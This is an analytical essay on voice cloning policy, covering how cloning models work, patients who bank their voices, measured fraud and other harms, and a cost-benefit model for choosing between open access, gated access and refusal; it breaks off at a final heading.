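# How to handle AI capabilities with few legitimate users: the case of voice cloning

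## What voice cloning does and the choice it gives providers

Voice cloning generates new speech that sounds like a particular real person, using a recording that need only be seconds long. Several companies sell it as an online service. People who are losing their speech to illness use it to preserve their own voices, while fraudsters use it to imitate other people. A company that offers cloning usually cannot tell which kind of customer it has. Voice cloning is the best-documented case of the wider problem of how to handle an AI capability that matters greatly to a small group but is also useful to a possibly larger group who would misuse it.

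Suppose a man has just learned that he has motor neurone disease, which destroys the nerve cells that control muscles, often including those used for speech. He opens an account with a voice cloning service, uploads some old voicemails and a clip from a family video, and types a sentence for the clone to speak. A fraudster opens an account with the same service, uploads a clip of a stranger from social media, and also types a sentence. The provider receives recordings of one voice and a line of text from each of them, and it cannot tell from the recordings whose voice it is or whether that person knows about the upload.

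Real customers resemble both. Mike, a consultant, was recording a video message during the pandemic when he noticed a change in his voice, caused by motor neurone disease. He cloned his voice with ElevenLabs, a company that sells synthetic speech (MND Association, *June 2026 Special Days*, 2026). The charity's *Voice banking services comparison chart* (2025), a guide for patients like him, lists what ElevenLabs requires. A quick clone takes 30 seconds of any talking, and a better one takes at least ten minutes, drawn from up to 100 files. Voicemails, WhatsApp messages and video are all allowed. A patient has files like these on his phone, and so do the people he has sent messages to. As for the other customer, *Not My Voice!* (Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang, 2024) collects 35 reported incidents from 2019 to 2023 in which synthetic speech caused harm. The motives of those who intended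 harm included fraud, trolling and swaying elections.

### How a model copies a voice

Voice cloning grew out of ordinary text-to-speech, the software that reads written words aloud. In the dominant designs, as Hutiri and colleagues describe them, one neural network predicts the acoustic features of the speech from letters or phonemes, and a second component, the vocoder, turns those features into a sound wave. Some newer systems do both in one step. A standard system speaks in a generic voice built in by its developer, while a cloning system also takes a recording as input and speaks in the recorded voice.

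OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) gives the clearest public account of how this works for a short recording. OpenAI first built the Voice Engine model in late 2022. The model trains on recordings paired with their transcripts and learns which sounds are most likely when someone reads a given text aloud, across many voices, accents and speaking styles. To copy a new voice, the user supplies 15 seconds of the person's speech, a transcript of it, and the new text. The model starts from random noise and removes the noise in steps (a process called diffusion) until what remains is close to how that person would say the new text.

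OpenAI does not train the model on the individual speaker. The model approximates *p(a | t, s)*, the probability of each possible piece of audio *a* given a text *t* and a voice sample *s*. Training fixes this function once for all speakers, so copying another person only requires changing *s*.

A company can therefore sell access to a cloning model without letting customers clone voices. In November 2023, OpenAI released a text-to-speech service with six preset voices, each based on a 15-second sample that OpenAI had made with a professional voice actor. The preset voices were technically clones, but customers could not supply their own samples.

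Voice cloning tools across the industry now need only a very short sample of speech. In September 2026, *Gemini 3.8 TTS can design voices from prompts and clone them* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS works from 30 seconds of audio, and *Cette nouvelle IA n’a besoin que de 10 secondes pour cloner votre voix* (Rakt, 2026) reported that ElevenLabs' newest model needs ten. Even shorter samples have worked for patients. Sarah Ezekiel lost her voice to motor neurone disease at 34, and her children grew up hearing her only through a robotic-sounding machine. The BBC's *MND left her without a voice* describes how, 25 years later, AI recreated her voice from eight seconds of scratchy audio.

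Short samples do limit the quality of a clone. ElevenLabs sets a minimum of ten seconds but recommends one to three minutes, and warns that uncommon accents may come out wrong. Noise in the recording carries over into the clone, and a voice sampled from calm narration may sound wrong when the text calls for strong emotion. To address the problem with emotion, *Rethinking Post-Training for Expressive Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech* (2026) uses the sample mainly to identify the speaker's voice and bases the delivery on the text. In listening tests, the expressiveness of the output depended less on that of the sample. This helps a patient whose only surviving recording is flat, but also a fraudster who has a stranger's cheerful holiday video and wants the stranger to sound terrified. The ethics statement in the *VoxMel TTS Technical Report* (2026), which presents another new cloning model, acknowledges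 that the model may enable impersonation, synthesis without consent and attacks on voice-based security checks.

### Instant clones, professional clones and live conversion

Voice Engine makes an instant clone, in which the sample steers the model during generation but does not change the model itself. For a professional clone, the provider trains the model further on a longer set of recordings, adjusting its parameters to fit that one speaker. This captures habits of delivery that a short sample misses and holds up better across different moods. ElevenLabs' technical explainer, *Voice cloning*, recommends about 30 minutes of clean audio for professional cloning. Limebear's online guide, *Instant vs. Professional Voice Cloning*, gives a range of 30 minutes to three hours, plus three to six hours of processing, and promises a result "virtually indistinguishable" from the speaker. That is a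 seller's description, but it is undisputed that professional clones are better than instant ones.

The longer method is also harder to abuse. A fraudster with only one short clip of a private person cannot use it, though one imitating a podcaster or politician could find enough audio. The extra steps also give the provider a natural point to run a check. For professional clones, ElevenLabs has the voice's owner record small samples and compares them with the uploaded ones. Its own material conflicts on instant clones. Limebear mentions only a confirmation that the user has the right to the voice, while the technical explainer describes a verification step for both types of clone. ElevenLabs says verification "is not a technical requirement of the synthesis", and the model would copy the voice just as well without it.

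A provider might therefore consider offering only professional clones. This would suit people who had done voice banking, which means recording your speech before you lose it to illness or surgery, so that a synthetic version can be made for later use. It would exclude Sarah Ezekiel, who had only eight seconds of recorded speech.

Live voice conversion needs no typed text. The user talks, and the software makes the words sound as if the target speaker said them. *X-VC* (2026) is one of several recent systems that can do this for a person absent from their training data, using only a reference recording. The engineering difficulty is delay, since the software has to convert speech that is still arriving. *MeanVC* (2025) converts it in slices of 160 milliseconds and takes about 52 milliseconds to process each on a single core of a server CPU, so the converted voice trails the real one by roughly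 a fifth of a second. *Zero-VC* (2026) reports a model that converts speech on a CPU about sixteen times faster than it is spoken, with a shorter built-in delay than most of its rivals.

An impostor with such a tool can hold a phone call, answer unexpected questions and pause where a person would. Because the software is so light, it may also run on the impostor's own computer, where no provider can see the request or apply safeguards. Typed cloning can now be used in conversation too. OpenAI lets approved customers attach a voice made from a recording to GPT-Live, its model for spoken dialogue, so that the AI composes the replies and the clone speaks them.

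### User, speaker and listener

Every voice clone affects the user who operates the software, the speaker whose voice it copies, and the listener who hears the result. When Mike clones his own voice, he is both user and speaker, and his listeners are mostly people who know about his illness. In a fraud, the three are different people, and neither the speaker nor the listener has consented.

Safeguards differ in which of these people they protect, and treating them as interchangeable causes a good deal of confusion. Evidence of consent protects the speaker, but it does little for a listener when the speaker is carrying out the deception or helping with it. In two of the incidents that Hutiri and colleagues collected, journalists cloned their own voices to show that a synthetic copy could defeat the voice checks that banks and tax offices use. They did it as a warning, and no harm followed,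 but even the most rigorous consent check would have allowed these clones because the speakers had fully consented.

Voice cloning can also harm speakers without impersonating them. In five of the incidents, companies took the voices of professional actors to build synthetic ones, some under contracts from 2005 and 2016, before the current technology existed. The companies wanted a type of voice, such as a female voice with a North American accent, and weren't trying to pass it off as any particular person's. Labeling the speech as synthetic would have been accurate but wouldn't have helped the actors, who were losing work.

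Swatting falls outside both protections. A swatting caller reports a fake emergency so that armed police go to a school or somebody's home. Some callers now use synthetic voices to stay anonymous, and any voice will do for that. The voice need not copy a real person, so there may be nobody whose consent is missing, and the people who suffer most never hear the call. A provider can act against swatting only by knowing its customers or being able to trace the audio back to them.

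Listeners cannot reliably tell a cloned voice from a real one. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, found that people took a clone and the real person for the same speaker about 80% of the time, and correctly recognised a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found that the clones they tested sounded realistic, but no more human than real voices. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that brief training changed listeners' brain responses to synthetic voices but did not improve their judgements.

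OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) sets out the terms for the first outside partners to test Voice Engine. Partners must get the speaker's explicit and informed consent and tell their audience that the voice is AI-generated. OpenAI watermarks the output and monitors use, which helps it find users who break the rules. It also forbids partners to build tools that let individuals create their own voices. This rule reduces risk to speakers and listeners but directly disadvantages people like Mike.

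Legitimate users are the group most easily overlooked in designing safeguards, because they need access and most safeguards reduce it. Even routine storage rules can reduce access. According to *Text-to-speech generation (TTS)*, the documentation for Google's current speech models, Google deletes a stored custom voice after a year without use. This limits how long an abandoned clone is available to steal, but it would also delete the voice of a patient who had banked it early and not used it because they could still speak.

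### The options

A provider with a working cloning model has six broad courses open to it.

- Open access: anyone with an account can clone any voice, perhaps after ticking a box to declare a right to it, which is known as self-attestation.
- Consent proof: the provider demands evidence that the speaker agreed, typically a recording of the speaker reading out a set sentence.
- Customer vetting: the provider checks who the user is, and what the voice is for, before switching the feature on.
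- A narrower product: the provider offers something nearby that copies nobody of the user's choosing, such as preset voices or a designed voice, which the model makes from a written description.
- Refusal: the provider keeps the capability to itself or turns down requests for it.
- Tracing afterwards: the provider marks the audio and keeps records, so that investigators can link a harmful clip to the account behind it.

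Providers combine these approaches. OpenAI lets every API customer create a designed voice, but only eligible customers who go through its sales team can clone one from a recording. They must then upload a recording of the speaker reading a consent sentence, along with a sample of the same voice. Google relies less on knowing the customer. It offers cloning through its developer tools, and its system checks that a spoken consent matches the sample. Constantin reports that the audio carries an embedded watermark and signed metadata about its origin. The man with the new diagnosis could therefore record his own consent for Google while he can still speak, but at OpenAI he would first need an organisation that the company had approved.

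A provider has little reason to screen customers if almost all of them are legitimate or almost none are. If a model could give step-by-step help with making a nerve agent, the public would lose almost nothing if the provider refused everyone. Software that transcribes voicemail has so few misusers that almost any check would annoy more people than it protected. Voice cloning has both legitimate users and misusers. Refusing everyone would take something irreplaceable from patients, and admitting everyone would let fraudsters clone strangers' voices, so the result depends on how well a safeguard can separate the two groups.

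It is hard to change the product so that it serves patients but not fraudsters, because both need the likeness to one real person. With many other risky tools, a developer can remove the dangerous part and keep most of the benefit. Some people with speech impairments can do without the likeness. Livox, one of OpenAI's early partners, makes a communication app for non-verbal people, and its users choose a voice that they feel represents them. A designed voice might work perfectly well for someone who has never spoken. But another early partner, a neuroscience institute in the Lifespan health system, had a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour. Her doctors used the soundtrack of a video she had made for a school project to restore her own voice, which no preset could have replaced.

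## Who uses cloned voices, and how much misuse has been measured

People who are about to lose their speech have the most at stake. Motor neurone disease (MND), usually called amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) in the US, weakens the muscles of the mouth, throat and tongue, so speech becomes slurred or faint and may stop altogether. About a quarter of patients have a form that affects speech and swallowing first, according to *Voice Banking for Individuals living with MND* (Judge and Hayton, 2022), a review of a voice banking service in Sheffield. These patients' voices may already have changed by the time they are diagnosed.

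Estimates of how many patients lose their speech depend on what researchers counted. The MND Association's *Voice banking for motor neurone disease* reports that speech changes in over 80% of people with the disease and that some lose it entirely. *Communication Support for People with ALS* reports that about 95% of patients in a Nebraska database became unable to speak before they died. The disease is rare. Judge and Hayton cite about 1.59 new cases a year per 100,000 people worldwide and 2.06 in England, which works out to roughly 130,000 new patients a year worldwide and 1,200 in England.

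Surgeons treat some cancers by removing part or all of the tongue (glossectomy) or the voice box (laryngectomy), which can leave the patient unable to speak. Patients may have only days to record their voice before the operation, and some cannot make a usable recording. *Implementing a Statistical Parametric Speech Synthesis System for a Patient* cites a study by Repova and colleagues of 61 people awaiting a total laryngectomy. The team judged 31 of them unsuitable for recording because their voices were already too poor or they did not cooperate well enough. Of the other 30, 18 were willing and able to finish, and each recorded between 210 and 1,400 sentences.

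### How a patient banks a voice

In traditional voice banking, the patient reads a set list of sentences into a headset microphone. The list has to cover the combinations of sounds that the software needs, and the ALS Association (2024) reported that it usually has 50 to 1,800 sentences. The provider builds a synthetic voice from the recordings, and the patient or a therapist installs it on a communication aid, often a tablet app. When the patient's speech fails, they type by touch, with a switch or by looking at letters on a screen, and the aid reads the words aloud in the banked voice. Some patients also record whole phrases to replay later, which therapists call message banking. This preserves the patient's real delivery but is limited to the phrases they recorded.

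This used to be a lot of work. Patients of the Sheffield service had to record 1,600 sentences. An assistant lent them a headset and, if necessary, a laptop, and offered up to six sessions of about an hour. It took between seven and 65 weeks, and 20 on average, to get from the headset's arrival to a finished voice, and patients could be losing their own voices to disease during that time.

Newer services ask for far less. The MND Association last revised its chart of the main ones in October 2025:

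| Service | Minimum recording | Price without charity funding |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs (instant clone) | 30 seconds of any talking | Free |
| Acapela | 50 phrases, about 8 to 10 minutes | About £90 a year, or £895 outright |
| Apple Personal Voice | 150 recordings | Free |
| SpeakUnique | 125 sentences, or 2 minutes of existing audio | £175, or £250 to repair a damaged voice |

The charity will pay for Acapela and SpeakUnique for people with the disease who apply. Acapela's voices work offline, but ElevenLabs' need an internet connection to speak new text, and Apple's run only on Apple devices. SpeakUnique supports only English.

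SpeakUnique, like ElevenLabs, accepts old recordings, and for many patients this matters more than the shorter recording time. If a patient records after motor neurone disease has affected the mouth and throat, the cloned voice will reproduce the impaired speech. The MND Association's *Voice banking and message banking* (2026) tells patients that the clearer their speech when they record, the better the result. With old recordings, patients can clone the voice they had before the diagnosis. In *Banking on My Voice* (Barry and El-Wahsh, 2025), Ian Barry, an Australian film and television director with the disease, describes reclaiming his earlier voice through ElevenLabs.

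Letting patients upload old recordings makes the safeguards harder to design. A patient who reads out 150 sentences at a provider's request more or less shows that the voice is his own, but uploading a wedding speech from 2015 doesn't show whose voice it is.

### How many patients do it, and whether it helps

Judge and Hayton reviewed the records of 62 people with motor neurone disease whom Sheffield's neurological services had seen in 2018 and 2019. Sixteen had tried voice banking and 15 had finished. Of those 15, six were using the voice on a communication aid. The other nine had not yet had significant changes to their speech, so everyone who had banked a voice and then needed it was using it.

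The low uptake seems to have had more to do with awareness than reluctance. The records of 36 of the 62 patients didn't mention voice banking, though therapists may have raised it without writing it down. Only seven patients had clearly turned the offer down. Sheffield had a dedicated service, which most places do not. In a survey by the International Alliance of ALS/MND Associations (2024), 88% of respondents either reported no voice banking service in their country or weren't sure whether there was one.

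These figures mostly date from when people had to record long lists of sentences to clone a voice. The task should attract more people now that it takes 30 seconds instead of 20 weeks, so current demand is probably higher than Sheffield's figure of one in four.

The evidence that a banked voice improves lives is weaker than the moving stories about it suggest. Seven of the 15 people who finished banking their voices in Sheffield returned a questionnaire. All seven said they would do it again, and one wrote that the grandchildren loved the voice, but others found it "a bit electronic" or disliked its pronunciation. Judge and Hayton also cite research in which some patients valued preparing for voice loss, regardless of the result. The Sheffield questionnaire had no control group, and neither does an Australian interview study on the acceptability of voice banking, registered with the Australian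 New Zealand Clinical Trials Registry.

A more recent study, *The tongue may not move, but the voice will* (Dange, Rao and colleagues, 2026), enrolled 34 cancer patients in Bengaluru who were about to have a glossectomy, to test instant voice cloning. Each patient recorded about 30 to 60 seconds of speech on an iPhone, in Kannada, Hindi, Tamil or Indian English. Eight recordings were too poor to use. The team cloned the other 26 voices from clips of 10 to 12 seconds, using IndicF5, an open-weight model, on an ordinary workstation with no internet connection. Each voice took about half an hour.

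The team then ran three speaker verification programs on the clones. Each clone generally resembled its patient's voice about as closely as different stretches of the patient's own speech resembled each other, and more closely than it resembled other patients' voices. There were exceptions, including one man's clone that scored 0.50 on a program where the average was 0.81.

After surgery, patients listened to their voice clones and rated them from 1 to 5 on a questionnaire that the team had written but not formally validated. The average score was about 4.5 for whether the voice was recognisably theirs, but only about 2.5 for emotional acceptance, which covered comfort and distress on hearing it. Families were somewhat more comfortable than patients. Dange and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether anyone communicated better or had a better quality of life.

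One item in the questionnaire was whether the listener would believe it was the patient if the voice came over the phone. Agreement is a success for the hospital, but it is also the answer a fraudster would want.

A patient who is refused a cloned voice can still speak through a communication aid with a stock voice, as 16 of the Sheffield patients did. They lose only the chance to sound like themselves. The studies give good reason to think that patients care about this, but none measures how much better off a cloned voice leaves them.

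### Deaf users, narrators and studios

Some deaf people want voice clones for reasons other than speech loss. *Seeing the Voice, Preserving the Self* (Atemnkeng, Boudreault et al., 2026) describes focus groups and design sessions for new text-to-speech tools with 27 participants, nearly all of them deaf or hard of hearing. It notes that some deaf people may want a faithful copy of their own voice because speaking is exhausting, while others may want one that keeps their identity but softens a deaf accent that strangers struggle to follow. Deaf video creators also report that their videos get less attention without a voiceover.

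A deaf user often can't check by ear how a synthetic voice sounds. One participant proudly demonstrated their speech software, then learned from the researchers that it sounded robotic and might have put off hearing listeners. A cloned voice would pose the same problem, since its owner may have no independent way to tell whether it sounds like them.

The larger group of customers is commercial. They make audiobooks, podcasts, tutorials, dubbed films and marketing clips, and many of them don't need to clone anyone's voice. Axios' *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers* notes that voice companies offer big libraries of ready-made voices for this work. An audiobook publisher that only wants a pleasant reader can use one of these. But a narrator who wants to correct a line without going back to the studio needs a clone of her own voice, and a film company that wants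 its star to sound like himself in Spanish needs a clone of his.

Published figures tend not to separate cloned voices from other synthetic voices. ElevenLabs says that its Impact Program, which gives free access to nonprofits and people with disabilities, works with over 2,500 organisations. They include the National Association for the Blind in India, which makes talking books, and a historic district that runs an audio tour of a covered bridge. Neither use obviously requires a copy of a particular person's voice. The program has also promised free, lifetime voices to one million people with permanent speech loss. That target would be ambitious even if everyone newly diagnosed with motor neurone disease over several years signed up.

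### What the FBI counted

The most-quoted number for misuse comes from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which summarises complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. In 2025 the center received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of about $893 million. They accounted for about 2% of all complaints and 4% of the $20.9 billion in total losses.

Very little of that money can be tied to cloned voices. The FBI puts losses to "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a frightened relative, at just over $5 million, or about 0.6% of the AI total. It is unclear from the report whether this figure covers all distress scams or only the calls in which victims suspected AI. If it covers all of them, the share from cloned voices is even smaller.

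Most of the losses came from other types of crime, as a selection of the FBI's categories shows. Each percentage is a share of all AI-related complaints or losses.

| Crime type | Complaints mentioning AI | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 (19%) | $632.0 million (71%) |
| Extortion | 1,764 (8%) | $2.9 million (0.3%) |
| Harassment or stalking | 763 (3%) | $1.4 million (0.2%) |
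| Romance and confidence scams, including distress calls | 626 (3%) | $19.0 million (2%) |
| Business email compromise | 135 (0.6%) | $30.3 million (3%) |

Voice cloning may be involved in any of these. Investment fraudsters use fake videos and voices of celebrities, but they also use chatbots to write thousands of messages. In business email compromise, a criminal poses as an executive or supplier to redirect a payment, either by email alone or with a cloned voice on the phone. The figures are not broken down by method. They are also incomplete, since the crime types listed for AI-related complaints add up to about 13,500 complaints and $799 million, leaving some 8,900 complaints and $95 million unaccounted for.

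The true figure may be higher. Many victims of fraud never report it, as AARP, an American organisation for older people, warns, and others report the crime without knowing that AI was involved. The FBI says many victims of investment fraud don't realise the extent of AI's role, but the figures it cites don't demonstrate this. Overall losses were more than $8 billion, against $632 million with a reported link to AI, and that gap would look the same if most of these scams had used no AI at all.

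It may also be lower, because the FBI applies the label "AI Related" to any complaint that mentions AI. If a victim loses $200,000 to a fake trading site and says in the complaint that the adviser's messages read like a chatbot's, the FBI counts the whole $200,000, even if the victim is wrong about the chatbot.

It is especially hard to tell whether a distress call used a cloned voice. Long before cloning worked well, criminals were calling grandparents and pretending to be grandchildren in trouble, relying on panic, sobbing and a bad line. A letter by Senator Maggie Hassan, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), describes a New York man who went to prison for his part in taking about $20,000 from three New Hampshire families. One victim recalled hearing "my son's voice full of terror". The man's sentence confirms the theft, but the letter's only evidence of cloning is what the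 victims believed they heard.

Victims can't establish by ear whether a call used a cloned voice. The listening tests by Barrington and colleagues give good grounds for doubting a victim who is sure the voice was real, and it would be odd to trust one who is sure it was fake. To establish that a call used a clone, investigators would need a recording, a record from the company that made the audio, or the criminal's own files, and most people do not record their phone calls.

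Rare, very large thefts also make annual totals unstable. Hassan's letter mentions a Hong Kong bank manager who authorised $35 million in transfers in 2020 after a cloned voice impersonated a client. That sum is larger than all the losses from AI-related business email compromise reported to the FBI in 2025, and about seven times the distress total. At the other extreme, police in Merrimack County, New Hampshire, looked into dozens of reports of calls with suspected AI voices in 2024. The calls deceived at least two residents, one of whom paid $5,000.

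Hassan also quotes a forecast by Deloitte, the consulting firm, that generative AI could enable up to $40 billion a year in American fraud losses by 2027. This is nearly twice the losses from all internet crime reported to the FBI in 2025, and about 45 times the reported losses related to AI. Under-reporting accounts for some of the difference. But the forecast covers fake documents and videos as well as voices, and it is not evidence of how much harm voice cloning does now.

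Criminals have used cloned voices to commit serious thefts. Reported losses from family distress calls are in the millions of dollars a year, not the hundreds of millions, though actual losses could be several times higher than reported. It is wrong to cite $893 million as the cost of voice cloning.

### Harm that does not show up as money

Dollar losses also leave out much of what people fear from cloning. *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues, 2026) bases its taxonomy of harms on 569 incidents from two AI incident databases and two US government sources, 2,221 Reddit posts and comments, and 1,067 reports that 187 Americans submitted directly. Of the 187, 96 were voice actors, whom the researchers approached partly through a professional association.

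The team identified 82 specific risks and grouped them under six headings:

- privacy, safety and data protection
- authentication, cybersecurity and espionage
- the integrity of information
- individual rights, labour and commercial integrity
- platform governance
- psychological and social harm

Fraud against families is a small part of the misuse of cloned voices. Other kinds need not cost anyone money, so they would barely show up in a table of losses. In Baltimore, police arrested a school athletic director on suspicion of cloning the principal's voice so that he seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks. Trolls cloned the voices of voice actors and posted videos that combined racist abuse with personal details, including home addresses, and one actor deleted their X account as a result. Another actor said players had run recordings from a game through a voice generator to make its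 characters perform pornography. An official with a public role said his wife had panicked several times over convincing fake calls.

Some of the harm comes from established businesses that pay for voice cloning. One actor told the researchers that a game company had cloned her voice to record "pick-up" lines, the small corrections for which studios normally hire the actor again. She is taking legal action. Such a studio is misusing the technology only because the actor did not agree, and to the cloning company it would look much like a legitimate customer, with a real business name and a professional recording.

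The study's numbers provide little evidence of how common any of this is. The 187 people averaged nearly six reports each, and some reports describe things that had not happened. One YouTuber wrote that he had experienced nothing so far but was sure that somebody would misuse his voice. Sharma and colleagues state that their taxonomy does not measure prevalence or severity. Hutiri and colleagues gathered 35 incidents, compared with 569 here, but the two teams searched different sources over different periods, so the difference does not show a sixteenfold rise. The study does establish that the incidents vary, and a safeguard that stopped every scam call would do nothing for the actor in the game or the school principal.

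### Users, requests and harm

People who favour restricting voice cloning often assume that legitimate users are a small minority. This might mean that few users are legitimate, that legitimate users make few of the requests, or that their benefits are small compared with the harm. One of these claims can be true while another is false.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people use a voice cloning service in a year and 100 of them misuse it. Each legitimate user clones two voices, perhaps their own and a colleague's. Each misuser clones 100, because fraud depends on trying many targets. The legitimate users make 19,800 clones and the misusers make 10,000, so 1% of the users make about a third of the clones.

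If misusers are a fraction *m* of users and each makes *r* times as many requests as a legitimate user, their share of requests is *mr* / (*mr* + 1 − *m*). With *m* at 1%, they would make half of all requests if *r* were 99. That would be a lot of requests to make by hand, but a misuser could automate them with a script.

Choosing a different unit can also make misuse a smaller share of the total. A scam call may need a minute of audio, while an audiobook runs for ten hours. If 100 of the legitimate users in the example each narrate one book, they alone produce 60,000 minutes of speech, compared with 10,000 minutes from all the misusers' clones. Misuse then accounts for at most a seventh of the audio generated. Depending on the unit, a company could truthfully describe the same service as 99%, two-thirds or at least 86% legitimate.

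Harm is not proportional to either count. Nearly all of it comes from the 1%, and probably from a few people within that group. Losses in the FBI's figures are similarly uneven. Business email compromise made up 0.6% of the complaints mentioning AI but 3% of the losses, while harassment and stalking made up 3% of the complaints and almost none of the losses. Benefit can be just as concentrated. If 50 of the 10,000 users are patients, they make up 0.5% of users and an even smaller share of requests, yet they may benefit more from the service than all the podcasters combined.

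The share of users who misuse the service indicates how many innocent customers a provider will inconvenience for every misuser it catches. The share of requests that involve misuse affects how much work its reviewers will have. Neither share can show whether restricting the service is worthwhile, because that depends on the size of the harms and benefits, not on the number of misusers and legitimate users.

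The assumption that legitimate users are few is sound for patients, who are almost certainly a small part of a market that also includes publishers, advertisers and video creators. It does not follow that misusers outnumber legitimate users as a whole, and none of the figures above supports that conclusion. The FBI's 22,364 complaints come from victims, and one criminal can have many victims. In a case unconnected with voice cloning, the bureau linked a single alleged network to more than 500 victims. If anything, the commercial uses make it more likely that most people who clone voices do so with permission. But this is a guess based on the kinds of users in the market, and it applies to users, not to requests.

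### What a senator asked the companies

The companies that run cloning services are best placed to replace such guesses with numbers. On April 16, 2026, Senator Hassan, the senior Democrat on Congress's Joint Economic Committee, wrote to four of them: ElevenLabs, LOVO, Speechify and VEED. The Joint Economic Committee's *Senator Hassan Presses Leading AI Voice Cloning Companies to Prevent Exploitation* (2026) announced the letters as part of a wider investigation into scams. Hassan did not accuse the companies of wrongdoing.

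In her letter to ElevenLabs, she asks how many users, and how many separate attempts, the company has caught violating its ban on cloning without consent. Her most useful question is how many of these it detected before the clone existed and how many only afterwards. She also asks how many users were banned for scams, whether customers must explain why they want a clone, and what the success rate is for the company's "no-go voices" system, which is meant to stop people cloning certain public figures. In 2024, a robocall in a cloned version of President Biden's voice reached thousands of voters in her own state.

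ElevenLabs told Axios that it had "a comprehensive set of safeguards", including blocks on cloning celebrities and a mix of automated and human review. The statement, as Axios reported it, contained no figures. The other three companies did not immediately respond to Axios.

Separate counts of the misuse attempts caught before and after generation would help show how well a safeguard works, not just how much misuse is attempted. If a company caught 900 attempts before generation and 100 afterwards, its checks would have stopped at least 900 clones. But both numbers cover only what the company noticed. A service with no detection could truthfully report zero attempts, and one that improved its detection would seem to have more misuse. To correct for this, a company would have to investigate a random sample of its clones, including those it had not flagged.

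Hassan also does not ask in the letter how many people clone voices in total, how many of them clone their own, or how many legitimate users the company's checks have turned away by mistake. ElevenLabs could therefore answer every question in the letter without revealing what share of its customers it has caught misusing voice cloning. If it had caught 1,000 misusers, for example, they would make up 20% of 5,000 customers but 0.02% of five million.

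## Weighing a small legitimate group against misuse

A company that knew exactly what share of its customers were misusers would still have to decide what to do about them. It can let everyone clone voices, refuse everyone, or set up a gate, meaning any check that admits some applicants and turns others away, such as proof of consent or customer vetting. A short calculation shows which choice does the most good, and refusal is not necessarily the best choice when misusers outnumber legitimate users.

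To limit a capability to approved users, a provider must be able to switch it on for some people and not others. Voice cloning companies can do this easily, as OpenAI does for its approved customers, but a chatbot's knowledge of a dangerous subject is harder to separate from the rest of the model. According to *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), developers without such a mechanism must offer a capability to everyone or to no one. The paper proposes training each risky capability into a module that the developer can remove for users who don't need it, an approach tried on models of up to five billion parameters.

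### Open access, a gate or refusal

Let *p* be the share of applicants who are legitimate, *b* the average benefit of serving one of them, and *h* the average harm of serving a misuser. A gate admits a share *t* of the legitimate applicants and a share *f* of the misusers. Checking each applicant costs *c*.

| Choice | Value per applicant |
|---|---|
| Open access | *pb* − (1 − *p*)*h* |
| Gate | *ptb* − (1 − *p*)*fh* − *c* |
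| Refusal | 0 |

Refusal scores zero because the provider neither helps nor harms anyone, and the other scores measure the difference from that.

If the check costs next to nothing, a gate beats refusal when *ptb* is greater than (1 − *p*)*fh*. Dividing both sides by *pfb* gives the condition:

*t*/*f* > ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (*h*/*b*)

The left side measures how well the gate separates the two groups. The right side is the number of misusers per legitimate applicant, multiplied by the harm one misuser does relative to the benefit one legitimate user gets. The gate has to be more accurate when legitimate users are scarce, though a large benefit to each of them partly offsets this.

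Doctors use the same formula to decide whether to test a patient before treating. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) traces it to an 1884 paper by Peirce on the value of tornado forecasts. Ill patients correspond to legitimate applicants, healthy patients to misusers, and treatment to access. In 1980, Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds from the formula. If a disease is rare enough, the doctor should neither test nor treat. If it is common enough, the doctor should treat without testing. Between the two thresholds, the test is worth doing. A voice cloning service likewise has a range of *p* in which a gate is the best choice. Refusal is better below that range, and open access is better above it.

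### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 people apply to clone a voice, of whom 20 are patients and 980 are misusers. Serving a patient does 10 units of good, and serving a misuser does 1 unit of harm. These numbers are invented, and the share of patients is deliberately low.

Open access produces 200 units of benefit and 980 of harm, for a score of −780. Suppose a gate admits 90% of the patients and 5% of the misusers. The 18 patients admitted gain 180 units and the 49 misusers do 49 units of harm, for a score of +131. Closing the service would score 0, so keeping it open with the gate is better overall. This is true even though nearly three-quarters of the people admitted are misusers, and a journalist who discovered that would reasonably call the gate a failure.

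Refusal becomes the better choice if the gate admits too many misusers. If it admits 30% of them, they do 294 units of harm against the patients' 180 units of benefit, and the score falls to −114. Harm and benefit are equal when the gate admits about 18% of misusers.

Even a small burden per check matters, because the provider has to check about 56 applicants for every patient it admits. The better gate's +131 units disappear if each check subtracts more than 0.131 units, or about 1.3% of the benefit to one patient.

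Gating is the best choice when legitimate users make up between about 0.6% and 49% of applicants with the better gate, or about 3% to 41% with the leakier one. The example's 2% falls just below the second range. The result therefore depends heavily on the assumption that legitimate users are rare. If 1,000 audiobook narrators also applied, each gaining one unit, open access would score +220. Even the leakier gate would score +786 if it admitted 90% of the narrators too.

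*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) proposes a similar calculation for AI capabilities in general, the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, which multiplies two ratios. The Value Ratio divides the total harm of misuse by the total benefit of legitimate use, which in the example is 980/200, or 4.9. The Targetedness Ratio divides the percentage by which a restriction reduces misuse by the percentage by which it reduces legitimate use. The better gate stops 95% of misusers and 10% of patients, a ratio of 9.5. The product, about 47, equals the harm the gate prevents (931 units) divided by the benefit patients lose (20 units).

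The leakier gate also does well by this measure, with a product of about 34, although refusal would be better. The ratio compares a restriction only with open access, so a provider that relied on it alone could keep running a service it ought to close. Anderljung and Hazell give DeepNude, an app that removed the clothes from people in photographs, as an example of a capability that should preferably not exist. But a service can be worth offering behind a good gate even when open access would do more harm than good, as in the voice-cloning example, where open access does nearly five times as much harm as good.

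### What refused people do next

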